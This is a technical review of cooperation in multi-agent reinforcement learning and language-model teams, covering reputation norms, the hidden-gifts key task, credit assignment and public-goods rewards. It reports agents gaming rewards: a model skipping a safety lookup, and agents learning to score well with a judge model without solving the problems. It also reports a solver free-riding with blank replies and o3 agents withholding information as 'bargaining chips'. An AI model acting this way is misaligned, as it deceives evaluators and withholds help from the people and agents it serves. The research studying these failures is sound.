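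### Reputation in place of changed rewards

A large population poses a different problem, because two agents may never meet again. Chiva Gil (2026) studied 500 agents that played single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a short paper from the AAMAS conference, reports the preliminary results. Each agent had a public reputation, good or bad, and saw its own and its partner's before choosing. A fixed rule, called a social norm, updated the reputations after each round. The agents trained on their ordinary payoffs.

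The table shows the reputation an agent gets for each choice under four norms.

| Norm | Defect on a bad partner | Defect on a good partner | Cooperate with a bad partner | Cooperate with a good partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Image Score | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Defection |
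| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good | Defection |

Both successful norms let an agent refuse to cooperate with a bad partner without losing its own good reputation. Under Image Score and Shunning, an agent that enforces the norm by refusing to cooperate with a defector damages its own reputation.

Cooperation under the successful norms depended on a tipping point. Suppose cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, and a fraction x of the population cooperates only with good agents. A good reputation is then worth about γxb in the next round, where γ is the discount on later reward. Cooperating pays if

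x > c / (γb)

With b four times c and γ = 0.9, about 28% of the population must already discriminate, or selfish learning leads back to defection. In the experiments, the Stern Judging norm needed fewer discriminating agents than the Simple Standing norm. The learning algorithm also mattered, which Chiva Gil suggests is one reason earlier researchers found reputation less effective.

If everyone discriminates, x is 1 and the condition becomes γ > c/b. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives the same condition for eight cooperative strategies when agents can almost always see reputations. In its simulation of Image Score, agents that began as constant defectors learned to cooperate with good partners. But the simulation made them always defect against bad partners, so they could not learn to avoid the penalty for refusing them.

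The reputation system passes the first test for an egalitarian design because its fixed rule isn't an agent. In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026) replaced the rule with a central learner that chooses the norm and earns reward when the population cooperates. This setup fails the test because the learner supervises the other agents. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents learn how to assign reputations along with their policies, so the design needs neither a central learner nor a preset rule. Other designs use reputation to alter rewards and so lose the advantage of leaving rewards unchanged. One example is *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025).

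In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) found that the Stern Judging norm sustained both cooperation and fairness, while some norms that judged behaviour towards insiders and outsiders differently led to unfair outcomes.

### Telling concern from strategy

Concern for a partner and a strategy of cooperating for later reward lead to the same behavior when two cooperators meet, but they should lead to different behavior in other situations.

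| Situation | Agent that values its partner's reward enough | Agent that cooperates only for its own later reward |
|---|---|---|
| The partner always defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| The partner always cooperates | Cooperates | Defects, once it finds that nothing follows |
| Both know it is the last round | Cooperates | Defects |
| The partner can never repay and nobody is watching | Cooperates | Defects |

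Baker ran only the first two of these tests, and the RUSP agents' behaviour matched neither column. They came to defect against the constant defector, which agents with unconditional concern for their partner would not do. They defected less against the constant cooperator, whereas a purely selfish player would have exploited it to earn 40 points over ten rounds instead of the 20 from cooperating. Most likely, they had learned to match their partner's behaviour and rarely tested whether defection would go unpunished. A test with a known last round would reveal more, but Baker's agents never saw when a game would end.

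In most of Baker's environments, agents also did better when their observations indicated high uncertainty about the stakes, even though the matrix they saw was accurate and everyone was selfish. Baker reports this only anecdotally. The result suggests that some of the cooperation depended on the possibility of shared rewards, and would weaken if agents were sure they had no stake in each other's rewards.

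## A collective reward that needs every agent to unlock a door

In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2026) built a task where agents usually can't tell who has helped them, and so can't reciprocate. Each agent has a locked door, all the agents share one key, and the largest reward comes only if every door is open. An agent that has finished with the key has to put it down for the next agent, which may never know that anyone did so. They call this a hidden gift.

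An agent loses nothing by helping, because the key is useless to it once its door is open. The task is therefore not a social dilemma, but agents trained with each of the standard methods tested succeeded less often than agents acting at random.

### One key and two doors

The researchers named their task Manitokan, after effigies where Plains Indigenous people of North America left goods for whoever came next. Two agents move on a 4-by-4 grid. The agents, one key and two identical-looking doors start each episode in random positions. Each agent sees an area of nine squares and has six actions: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up the key, drop the key and open a door. It can open only its own door, and only while holding the key. An episode ends when both doors are open or after 150 steps.

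In a successful episode, the agents earn the following rewards.

| Event | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| A picks up the key and opens its door | 0.5 | 0 |
| A drops the key | 0 | 0 |
| B picks up the key and opens its door | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

The last door gives B its individual reward of 0.5 and gives both agents a collective reward of 1. The collective reward equals the sum of the individual rewards, so it would be 2 with four agents.

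If A keeps the key, A finishes with 0.5 and B with nothing, so a selfish policy can earn a third of the full reward. But the collective reward doesn't allow the neglect that occurred in Cleanup, because no agent receives it if any door stays closed.

When B finds the key, its view is the same whether A has just used the key or nobody has touched it, though on such a small grid B may sometimes be close enough to see A drop it. If B is then out of A's sight, A first learns that the gift was useful when the collective reward arrives.

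### Why necessary help can be hard to learn

Dropping the key earns no immediate reward. It leads to a reward only if the partner finds the key, carries it to the right door and opens that door before the episode ends. Early in training the partner acts almost at random, so most well-timed drops earn nothing. An agent that drops the key too early may also lose the 0.5 it would have earned at its own door.

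A rough calculation shows how rare success is under random play. Suppose that whenever the key is free, there is a 1 in 5 chance (p) that an agent with a closed door picks it up and opens the door. After each opening except the last, suppose there is a 1 in 2 chance (d) that the agent drops the key in time for the next one. If these events are independent, the chance that n agents open all their doors is

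pⁿ × dⁿ⁻¹

| | Two agents | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all doors open | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Chance that the first drop leads to the collective reward | 1 in 5 | 1 in 500 |
| Collective reward | 1 | 2 |
| Average gain from the first drop | 0.2 | 0.004 |

The values of p and d are illustrative, though 1 in 50 is similar to the few percent that random agents achieved in the experiments. The estimate for four agents is probably too high, because it assumes each agent has as much time as in a group of two. Malenfant and Richards tested only two agents, but they expect the delay between a drop and the collective reward to grow in proportion to group size.

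Even with four agents, dropping the key is the best choice, because it earns an agent 0.004 on average and keeping it earns zero. An agent that knew the rules and the odds would always drop it, but a learning agent has to discover this from experience, and 499 times out of 500 dropping the key earns no more than keeping it.

Training can also make success rarer. The individual reward encourages agents to open doors, but nothing encourages them to drop the key until they first receive the collective reward. Suppose p rises to 90% while d falls to 1%. Two agents then open both doors in 0.8% of episodes, compared with 2% under random play. If d had stayed at 50%, they would have succeeded in about 40% of episodes.

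### What the standard methods learned

Malenfant and Richards tried nine methods, all with a memory of earlier observations. They trained each in ten separate runs, with 32 copies of the task per run and 10,000 episodes per copy.

| Method | How it works | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| VDN, QMIX, QTRAN | Combine the agents' value estimates into one for the group | Stopped dropping the key, and either held it or avoided it |
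| MAVEN | Adds more varied exploration | Stopped dropping the key |
| COMA | Compares an agent's action with its alternatives | Dropped the key occasionally but had no collective success |
| MAPPO | Limits each policy change and uses a central value estimate | Opened their own doors but almost never dropped the key |
| SAF | Adds a learned channel for communication | Opened their own doors but almost never dropped the key |
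| IPPO | Limits each policy change and trains agents separately | Kept dropping the key, one agent more often as the other did so less |
| Policy gradient | Makes actions more likely when more reward follows | Rarely dropped the key and had a little collective success |

Ideally, each episode has one drop, after the first agent has opened its door. Several methods designed for teams failed to open even one door reliably. Malenfant and Richards suspect that when agents share value estimates, one agent's many unrewarded experiences outweigh the other's occasional reward.

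Hidden gifts may not be the only reason VDN, QMIX and QTRAN had trouble. Like a deep Q-network, they learn by estimating the values of actions. In a separate test with one agent, one key and one door, a deep Q-network never got above 50% success, while ordinary policy gradient and PPO (the method behind MAPPO and IPPO) learned the task. Part of the trouble may therefore be with rare rewards in general. The MAPPO result is better evidence that passing on the key is hard to learn, because those agents had learned to use the key themselves.

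### What agents needed to know

One possible explanation was that agents couldn't tell when to drop the key. Malenfant and Richards therefore told each agent whether its door was open and whether it was holding the key. They retested MAPPO, QMIX, COMA and policy gradient, and all four still did worse than random.

The researchers then added each agent's own last action to its observations. Policy gradient agents opened both doors far more often than random agents, while the other methods still failed. It is unclear why the PPO-based methods failed. The researchers suggest that limiting each policy change may work badly when a partner's learning keeps changing the rewards.

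This result suggests that the main difficulty lay with the giver, A. B can use the key without knowing that A left it there, but A has to connect dropping the key with a reward that arrives many steps later. A can use its memory and its knowledge of its last action to make that connection.

Agents that saw their last two or four actions did worse than agents that saw only their last one, while those that saw eight or sixteen did about as well. When the researchers shuffled the order of the actions for agents that saw eight, success fell almost to zero.

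The cooperation also depended on the order in which the agents moved. In the main experiments, the same agent always moved first within each time step. Alternating the order between episodes greatly reduced success, and randomizing the order nearly eliminated it. The agents may have learned a fixed rule for who takes the key first, which would be less useful than a general habit of passing it on.

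### Correcting for a partner that is still learning

The value of A's gift depends on B's policy, which changes throughout training. Malenfant and Richards derived a correction from learning-aware methods, which adjust an agent's training to account for its partner's learning. They separate each agent's expected reward into an individual part and a collective part, J_c, then add a term for the collective part. In simplified notation, the update for agent i is

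E[Q_i ∇_i log π_i + Ψ ∇_i ∇_j J_c], where Ψ = 1 / E[log π_c]

E is an average over episodes, and ∇_i measures the effect of a small change in agent i's policy. Q_i is agent i's expected reward after an action, π_i is the probability of that action, and π_c is the probability of the action taken when the collective reward arrives.

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. In the second, ∇_i ∇_j J_c measures how much the benefit of changing one agent's policy depends on the other's policy. For example, B getting better at opening its door makes the collective reward more likely only if A drops the key. Ψ sets the weight of this term, and its magnitude grows as the final action becomes more certain. Ψ is about −1.4 when that action has a probability of 50% and −9.5 at 90%.

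A second version, called self-correction, replaces the partner's policy with the agent's own, so it doesn't need access to the partner's policy or give the agent a reason to steer its partner's learning. This makes it a better fit for an egalitarian design than the full correction.

The researchers tested both versions on policy gradient agents that could see their last action, and extended training to 26,000 episodes. With or without a correction, agents ended up succeeding in roughly half of episodes or a little more, and differed mainly in how steady their success rates were. Without a correction, the rates varied widely, with sharp spikes. The full correction made them somewhat steadier, and self-correction made them steadiest. When only one of the two agents used self-correction, results still varied less, but the agents learned more slowly and succeeded less often than when both used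 it.

Malenfant and Richards also tested LOLA, an earlier learning-aware method. By the end, its typical success rate was similar to self-correction's, but its results varied more. The comparison slightly favours self-correction, because that method needs to know in advance which part of the reward is collective, and LOLA doesn't have that information.

The experiments are more convincing than the derivation. The proof treats the average of log π_c as the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, but entropy is the negative of that average. The proof also assumes that the agents obtained the collective reward in that episode. Without a collective reward the correction is zero, so it can't help agents find their first success and can only make learning steadier afterward. But the correction does seem to affect cooperation directly, because agents trained with its sign reversed competed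 for the key and avoided dropping it.

### How much to pay, and for what

Raising the collective reward would not reduce the number of tries an agent needs to learn that dropping the key is worthwhile. In the four-agent example, a reward of 100 instead of 2 would raise the average gain from the first drop to 0.2, the same as with two agents. The reward would also stand out more clearly against the 0.5 for opening a door, but it would still follow only one drop in 500. A larger reward increases the random variation in the results by the same factor as the average, so an agent with a success rate of 1 in 500 still needs about 125 times as many tries as one with a rate of 1 in 5.

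Without the individual reward, no agent could earn anything until every door was open, so cooperation would be strictly necessary. When Malenfant and Richards removed that reward for their successful policy gradient agents, collective success fell sharply. The individual reward of 0.5 for opening a door lets selfish agents earn something without cooperating, but it also gets them to practise opening doors, and a dropped key is useless to an agent that can't do that. With only the individual reward, whichever agent reached the key first earned the 0.5, and the pair never opened both doors.

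Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found similar hoarding in a larger task without a collective reward. Four agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid with a different type of berry in each quarter. At the end of each episode, an agent's reward rose steeply with the number of types it had collected. Agents could leave berries for each other near trees in the centre, but over 7,000 episodes they learned to almost never drop any. Sharing was convenient but not necessary, because an agent could also walk to the other quarters and gather the berries itself.

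Designers can also reward the helpful act directly. In the key task, a one-time reward for dropping the key after opening one's own door made collective success rise faster, although Malenfant and Richards report that agents still struggled. Penalizing agents for holding the key after opening their doors had the opposite effect, and the agents seemed to avoid the key altogether. The paper gives the penalty as 0.5 per step in one place and 1 in another. Even at 0.5, an agent that holds the key for two more steps loses 1 point after gaining 0.5 from its door, so it would have done better never to pick up the key.

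Rewarding the agent for dropping the key is safe only if it can't collect the reward repeatedly. Suppose every drop earned 0.5. An agent with 100 steps left could drop the key and pick it up again 50 times for 25 points, while letting its partner use the key would earn it 1. It would also have a reason to keep the key from its partner, because opening the second door ends the episode. Subtracting 0.5 each time the agent picks the key up again would cancel the gain from this cycle.

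The designer could also replace the all-or-nothing reward with smaller rewards for partial success. With four agents, each could get 0.5 whenever any door opens, for the same collective total of 2. Under the earlier assumptions, the average gain from the first drop would rise from 0.004 to about 0.11, and the first reward would often come soon afterwards.

Rewarding each door separately makes cooperation easier to learn, but it also reduces what the other agents lose by leaving one locked out, from 2 points each to 0.5. Suppose three doors are open, the fourth agent is certain to succeed if it gets the key, and the current holder loses 1 point by handing it over. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the holder gains 2 points for that 1-point loss, so it gives up the key. With a reward for each door, it gains only 0.5, so it does better by keeping the key.

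Rewarding only the team's final result has a different weakness if agents can succeed without the intended help. An undated abstract published by Mila, the Quebec AI institute, describes a game for language models in which one agent can keep a small reward or give it up to check a hidden safety fact that another agent needs. After an automated method rewrote the instructions for one model, Muse Spark 1.1, its team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but its use of the lookup fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The agents were relying on a learned link between ranks and labels, and when the researchers changed that link, success fell to 12.5% and then to zero. The researchers' CREDIT method replays the agents' actions with different hidden facts and rewards help only when it changes the outcome.

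## Language-model teams trained on one shared score

When several language models each write part of an answer, a designer can score the finished answer without knowing which model did what. The simplest way to train such a team is to give every model the same score. Without individual rewards, the neglect that a summed reward allowed in Cleanup can't occur, but a model can still free-ride on the others' work.

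### Two models write one program

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small language models to write Python functions together. One wrote a helper function, and the other wrote a main function that could call it. The models worked at the same time, and neither saw the other's code. A program joined the two parts and scored the result in stages. It checked that both functions were present and that the syntax was valid, counted the tests the code passed, and added a bonus if the main function made proper use of the helper. The code earned points at each stage only if it had met the requirements of the earlier ones.

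This design is egalitarian because neither model supervises the other. The reward requires some cooperation, since neither model can score well if its partner leaves out a function. But the main model can solve the whole problem itself and lose only the bonus.

The training method extends group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train a single language model by reward. The pair makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each:

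advantage = score of the attempt − average score of all the attempts

Training makes both models' responses more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose four attempts score 4, 3, 2 and 1, for an average of 2.5.

| Helper function | Main function | Score | Advantage for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Uses the helper well | 4 | +1.5 |
| Useless | Solves the problem alone | 3 | +0.5 |
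| Correct | Misuses the helper | 2 | −0.5 |
| Useless | Relies on the helper and fails | 1 | −1.5 |

Training reinforces a useless helper function in the second attempt because the main model solved the problem without it, and discourages a correct one in the third because the main model used it incorrectly. These errors can average out, since the correct helper function still has the higher average advantage over all four attempts (0.5 versus −0.5). If every attempt gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the pair learns nothing from that problem.

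Liu and colleagues first used HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems. Some are too simple to divide between two models, and these pushed the main model towards merely wrapping the helper function in another function. The researchers therefore built another set, CoopHumanEval, from problems that two models could usefully share. The table shows the percentage of tests passed by pairs of 3-billion-parameter models and by a single 7-billion-parameter model.

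| | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| Single model after training | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Untrained pair | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Trained pair | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Trained pair with error reports and a second try | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Training greatly improved the pairs. With one try each, they beat the single model only on the problems chosen for cooperation. The comparison in the last row favors the pairs because they had a second try and the single model didn't. Liu and colleagues also didn't train a pair on separate rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether a shared score works better.

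In some solutions, the models had the helper function do the core work and the main function add a fallback in case the helper failed. In others, the main function split the problem and left part of it to the helper. When few training problems suited cooperation, the main model usually wrote a fallback. The fallback protects the team against bad helper code but also makes the helper less necessary.

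In another experiment, two models each summarised the same Reddit post, one briefly and one in detail. Their score depended on the summaries' lengths, shared vocabulary and use of transition words. After training, the pair scored 94.5 out of 100, compared with 23.2 for an untrained pair. None of these criteria measures accuracy, so two similar summaries could score well even if both misrepresented the post.

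### When one agent stops contributing

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports lazy agents in ReMA, an earlier system for solving mathematics problems. In ReMA, a planner that proposes steps and checks progress takes turns with a solver that carries out the steps. One model plays both roles under different instructions, and both roles train on whether the final answer is correct. ReMA only partly meets the definition of an egalitarian design, because the reward is shared but the planner directs the solver.

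One problem was to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner noticed that L appears twice but missed the second E, so it calculated 7!/2! = 2,520 instead of the correct 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. The solver sent a blank reply, then gave 2,520 as the final answer. In a team trained with the researchers' revised method, the planner asked which letters appeared more than once, and the solver identified both L and E.

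Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by hiding one of its messages from the model and recording how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had considerable influence. During training, the solver's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, dropped from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. Instructions to avoid trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the solver still had less influence than before training.

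The reward included no penalty for effort that the solver could avoid by sending a blank reply. Zhang and colleagues attribute this behavior to the training objective, which divides the training signal from each conversation by its number of turns. If two conversations both reach the right answer and get an advantage of 1, each turn counts for 1/2 in a two-turn conversation and 1/4 in a four-turn one. Training therefore more strongly reinforces the choices that led to the shorter conversation. During the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied replies were indeed shorter than the rest.

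This explanation holds only for conversations that succeed. If the short and long conversations both fail and get an advantage of −1, each turn counts for −1/2 in the short one and −1/4 in the long one, so training discourages the short one more. This follows from Zhang and colleagues' own formula, although they write that shorter failures receive the smaller penalty. Dividing by the number of turns could still produce lazy solvers if planners often got the right answer alone, as they might on easy problems.

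Their remedy begins by removing the division. It then adds a small bonus for influence, based on how much a message raises the probability of the one that follows:

influence = log(probability with the message) − log(probability without it)

If the next message has a probability of 0.5 when the model can see the solver's reply and 0.1 when it can't, the reply's influence is log 0.5 − log 0.1 = log 5, or about 1.6. A blank reply would usually score close to zero. The paper writes the subtraction in the opposite order, which is probably a mistake because it would give helpful messages the lowest scores. The method averages the influence score over similar messages from other attempts, so it depends less on exact wording. A misleading message can be as influential as a useful one, which is a reason to keep the bonus small relative to the reward for a correct answer.

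The last change lets the solver discard its earlier work and start again. The solver earns a bonus if restarting makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The model first had to learn from prepared examples how to restart, an extra stage of training that the simpler systems didn't need.

The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, by model size in billions of parameters.

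| Model size | One trained agent | Untrained pair | Pair trained with ReMA | Pair with the revised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7% | 30.6% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 | 55.1% | 50.2% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 | 58.1% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

Pairs trained with ReMA did better than untrained pairs but worse than a single agent trained alone. With the revised training, pairs beat the single agent at every model size, though some of the gains were small. On one benchmark of 30 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter pair solved six and the single agent solved five.

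The option to restart seems to account for much of the pair's lead over a single agent. On the four benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time, the full method averaged 50.0% and the single agent 46.2%. The pair's average fell to 47.2% without restarts, to 43.6% without the influence bonus, and to 45.0% with the division by turns restored. Preventing laziness may therefore have done little more than raise the pair's score to about that of a single agent.

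The revised training was also more stable. With the 7-billion-parameter model, ReMA's reward fell to zero after about 150 training steps, while the revised version kept learning. Zhang and colleagues also used a separate model to score every turn of ReMA's conversations, but training collapsed after 30 steps. They attribute this to the agents learning to get high scores instead of solving the problems.

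### Credit for changing the result

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under a shared reward as a known failure of language-model teams. Several recent methods try to prevent it by estimating each agent's effect on the team's result rather than on the next message.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) credits each agent with the difference between the team's actual result and the result the team would get without that agent. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point. If both of two agents are necessary, removing either one loses the point, so each gets 1 point of credit. If either could have solved the problem alone, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero, even though someone had to do the work. The method often improved the performance of pairs of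 agents on mathematics problems, but the gains varied between models and datasets.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) adds a reward based on the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. In both examples above, each agent would get half a point, because one of the two possible orders gives it full credit and the other gives it none. The agents' shares always add up to the team's score, but the number of combinations to consider grows quickly with team size. The method also keeps the shared score for accuracy.

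### The cost of contributing to a public good

Lazy agents appeared in ReMA even though the reward did not penalize effort. If each agent is penalized for its own effort, for example for the amount of text it generates, a selfish agent also has a reason to do less. Economists study this problem with the public goods game, in which players pay individually for something that benefits the whole group.

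Suppose each of four agents can contribute effort, which takes 1 point from its own reward and produces 3 points split equally among all four. A contributor gets back 3/4 = 0.75 of a point, so contributing lowers its reward by 0.25. The table shows an agent's reward according to how many of the other three contribute.

| Other contributors | Reward for contributing | Reward for free-riding |
|---|---|---|
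| 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.25 |

An agent always scores 0.25 points more by free-riding. If all four agents free-ride, they get nothing, though they could have had 2 points each. In a group of two, each contributor would get back 1.5 points and come out ahead, while in a group of three, contributors would break even.

The problem disappears if the agents also share the cost. Each effort then adds 3 − 1 = 2 points to the group's total and 0.5 to every agent's reward, including the contributor's. But sharing everything brings back the credit assignment problem, and an agent that wastes computing time bears only a quarter of the cost.

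### A reward for effort in sequence

*Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) kept the costs individual and added a bonus for contributing. Its agents answer a question one after another, and the last agent's answer counts as the team's. Depending on the version, each agent sees either the previous answer or all the earlier ones. No agent coordinates the others, so the design is egalitarian, although the last agent has the most control over the result.

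Agent i trains on the reward

R_i = −ℓ_i + (ρ/n) C + γ (c_i/B) C − P if C is below B

Here ℓ_i is the cost of the agent's response, c_i is its quality score, C is the score of the final answer and n is the number of agents. B is the score the team needs to succeed, and P is the penalty every agent receives if the team falls short. The term with ρ is an equal share of the team's result. The term with γ is the bonus, which depends on the agent's own quality and the team's.

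For the earlier example, let ρ = 3 and n = 4, and suppose each extra unit of quality takes 1 point from an agent's reward and raises the final score by one unit. The agent gets back 0.75 from the equal share. If the team's score is already at the threshold, so that C = B, the bonus adds at least γ more. With γ = 0.5, the agent gets back at least 1.25 in total, which is more than the 1 point it gave up.

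Liang and colleagues proved that if ρ, γ and P are large enough, the game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, each agent makes the best choice given whatever the earlier agents did. In this game's equilibrium, every agent contributes and the team succeeds. The proof assumes that better responses take more effort, that each further improvement takes more effort than the last, and that every response has at least some minimum quality above zero.

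The proof relies heavily on its conditions. The first requires ρ/n to exceed the cost of an agent's most expensive unit of quality, which in the example means ρ must be above 4. At ρ = 5, an agent gets back 1.25 from its equal share alone, so the free-rider problem is gone before the bonus is added. The bonus matters more when an agent's effort has little effect on the final answer, as when later agents ignore an early response.

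Assuming a minimum quality also guarantees part of the conclusion, because if no response can score zero, every agent contributes something under any policy, even the laziest. In the earlier version, Liang and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that the equilibrium depends on this, since a language model must always produce a response, whereas a person could do nothing. But the solver in ReMA gave blank replies, which suggests that trained models can also contribute nothing.

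In the 2025 version, the bonus depended only on the agent's own quality score, so an agent could receive the full bonus while the team did badly. The 2026 version multiplies the bonus by the team's final score.

Liang and colleagues tested teams of three small models: Qwen3 (8 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and SmolLM2 (1.7 billion). Each model had a separate controller that chose the settings for its response, and training adjusted only the controllers. The table compares accuracy with and without the public-goods mechanism on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

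| Team | Answers each agent sees | MMLU, without → with | GSM8K, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Previous one | 72% → 78% | 79% → 93% |
| Three copies of Qwen3 | Previous one | 71% → 78% | 77% → 94% |
| Three different models | All earlier ones | 71% → 72% | 77% → 96% |
| Three copies of Qwen3 | All earlier ones | 68% → 80% | 74% → 95% |

The mechanism helped in every case, by as much as 21 percentage points. Liang and colleagues switched it on or off as a whole, so the comparison doesn't show how much the bonus contributed. A single Qwen3 model, given a few worked examples, scored 67% on MMLU and 92% on GSM8K. So on the mathematics problems, much of the gain recovered accuracy that the teams had lost by working in sequence.

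The order of the agents also mattered. Teams that ended with SmolLM2 scored 61% to 72% on GSM8K, while those that ended with either larger model scored 90% to 96%. SmolLM2 alone scored at most 52%, so the earlier answers helped it, but it still got many problems wrong that Qwen3 could solve alone. The equilibrium predicts that all three agents make an effort, but these scores can't establish that because they measure only the final answer.

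### When help is free but models withhold it

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies language models that could help each other without giving anything up, so the effort of helping can't explain their failures. The researchers tested existing models without further training. Ten copies of the same model played 20 rounds, each with two tasks at a time. A task was worth $10,000 in simulated revenue and required four pieces of information, many of them held by other agents. Agents could request and send pieces without limit or penalty, and they kept a copy of anything they sent.

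Each agent's payoff came only from its own tasks, so sending information neither helped nor hurt the sender, but every agent had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that requested every missing piece of information, granted every request and submitted tasks immediately completed 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17% as many, while the less capable o3-mini completed 103.

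A low score could mean that agents refused to share or that they didn't know how to play. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. They tested willingness to help by having a program make all the requests, which the agents still had to decide whether to grant. To test ability, a program granted every request, but the agents still had to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total.

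| Model | No automation | Automatic requests (willingness) | Automatic replies (ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

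The clearest case of withholding is o3, which played almost perfectly when it didn't have to rely on other copies of itself to share. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was poor at requesting information and finishing tasks. GPT-4.1-mini did badly at both.

The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It granted about 95% of requests without automation, but its score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when a program made the requests. If automation had only removed the need to ask, the score should have stayed the same or risen. The automatic requests probably changed how the agents behaved, for example because there were more of them or they came without an offer in return. The test therefore measures willingness to answer those particular requests, which may differ from willingness to help in general.

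The agents' private notes support the diagnosis for o3. Explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage appeared in 39.3% of its notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called some information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and sending it carried no penalty. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that such notes may rationalise a choice rather than cause it. In OpenAI's multi-agent training, by contrast, some agents gave up their own scores.

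The study covered eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. It found almost no correlation between general capability and performance in the game (r = 0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* proposes different remedies for models that are unwilling to cooperate and models that are unable to. Step-by-step instructions to request missing pieces, grant requests and submit finished tasks roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's output. A $1,000 bonus for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output to about 100 tasks, but the simple program completed twice as many. Each bonus was 10% of a task's value, and a task could need four pieces from other agents, so bonuses could total 40% of its value. The environment ignored duplicates, so agents could not earn bonuses by sending the same piece repeatedly.

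Hiding public information, including the other agents' revenues, helped several models, possibly by making the game feel less competitive. But it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%. Yadav and colleagues suggest that stronger cooperators use this information to coordinate.

A fully shared reward would also give agents a reason to help. Each completed task would pay every agent $10,000/10 = $1,000, the same as the bonus for sending one piece. Helping would earn an agent this money only if it led to a finished task, so the agent would have no reason to send useless information. No one has tested whether training on such a reward would have stopped o3 from withholding information.

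## Language models trained on separate rewards in social dilemmas

A shared score requires a designer who can train the whole team. Language models that act for different people or companies will usually have separate rewards, so they need to cooperate only if their partners respond to greed by no longer cooperating. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained pairs of models under these conditions. Ordinary training made the models greedy, so the researchers changed the training rule and kept the rewards the same.

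### Three games for two models

Each game lasts ten rounds, and each model's reward is its own points. One game is the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers labelled the moves A and B and left out the game's name so that models couldn't rely on text about it from their earlier training.

In Split No-Comm, the models divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. An item is worth 1 or 10 points, depending on its type and the player, and both players see all the values. Each player then states how many hats, books and balls it wants. If the requests for one type add up to more than ten, the players split that type in proportion to their requests.

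Trust-and-Split has only coins to divide, but adds private information and conversation. A round goes as follows.

1. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1. Neither can tell from its own hand which player it is.
2. Each player sends the other a message, which may be true or false.
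3. Both propose at the same time how many of the ten coins to keep.
4. If the proposals add up to ten or less, each player gets what it proposed. Otherwise they split the coins in proportion to their proposals.
5. Both see the hands and proposals, so any lie comes out before the next round.

Suppose A holds rock and B holds scissors. If A proposes ten coins and B proposes none, A earns 100 points and B earns 0. If both propose ten, each gets five coins, so A earns 50 points and B earns 5. B's greedy proposal gains it 5 points and reduces A's score by 50. The table gives a player's average points per round in each game, calculated from the rules assuming players know how much a coin is worth to each of them.

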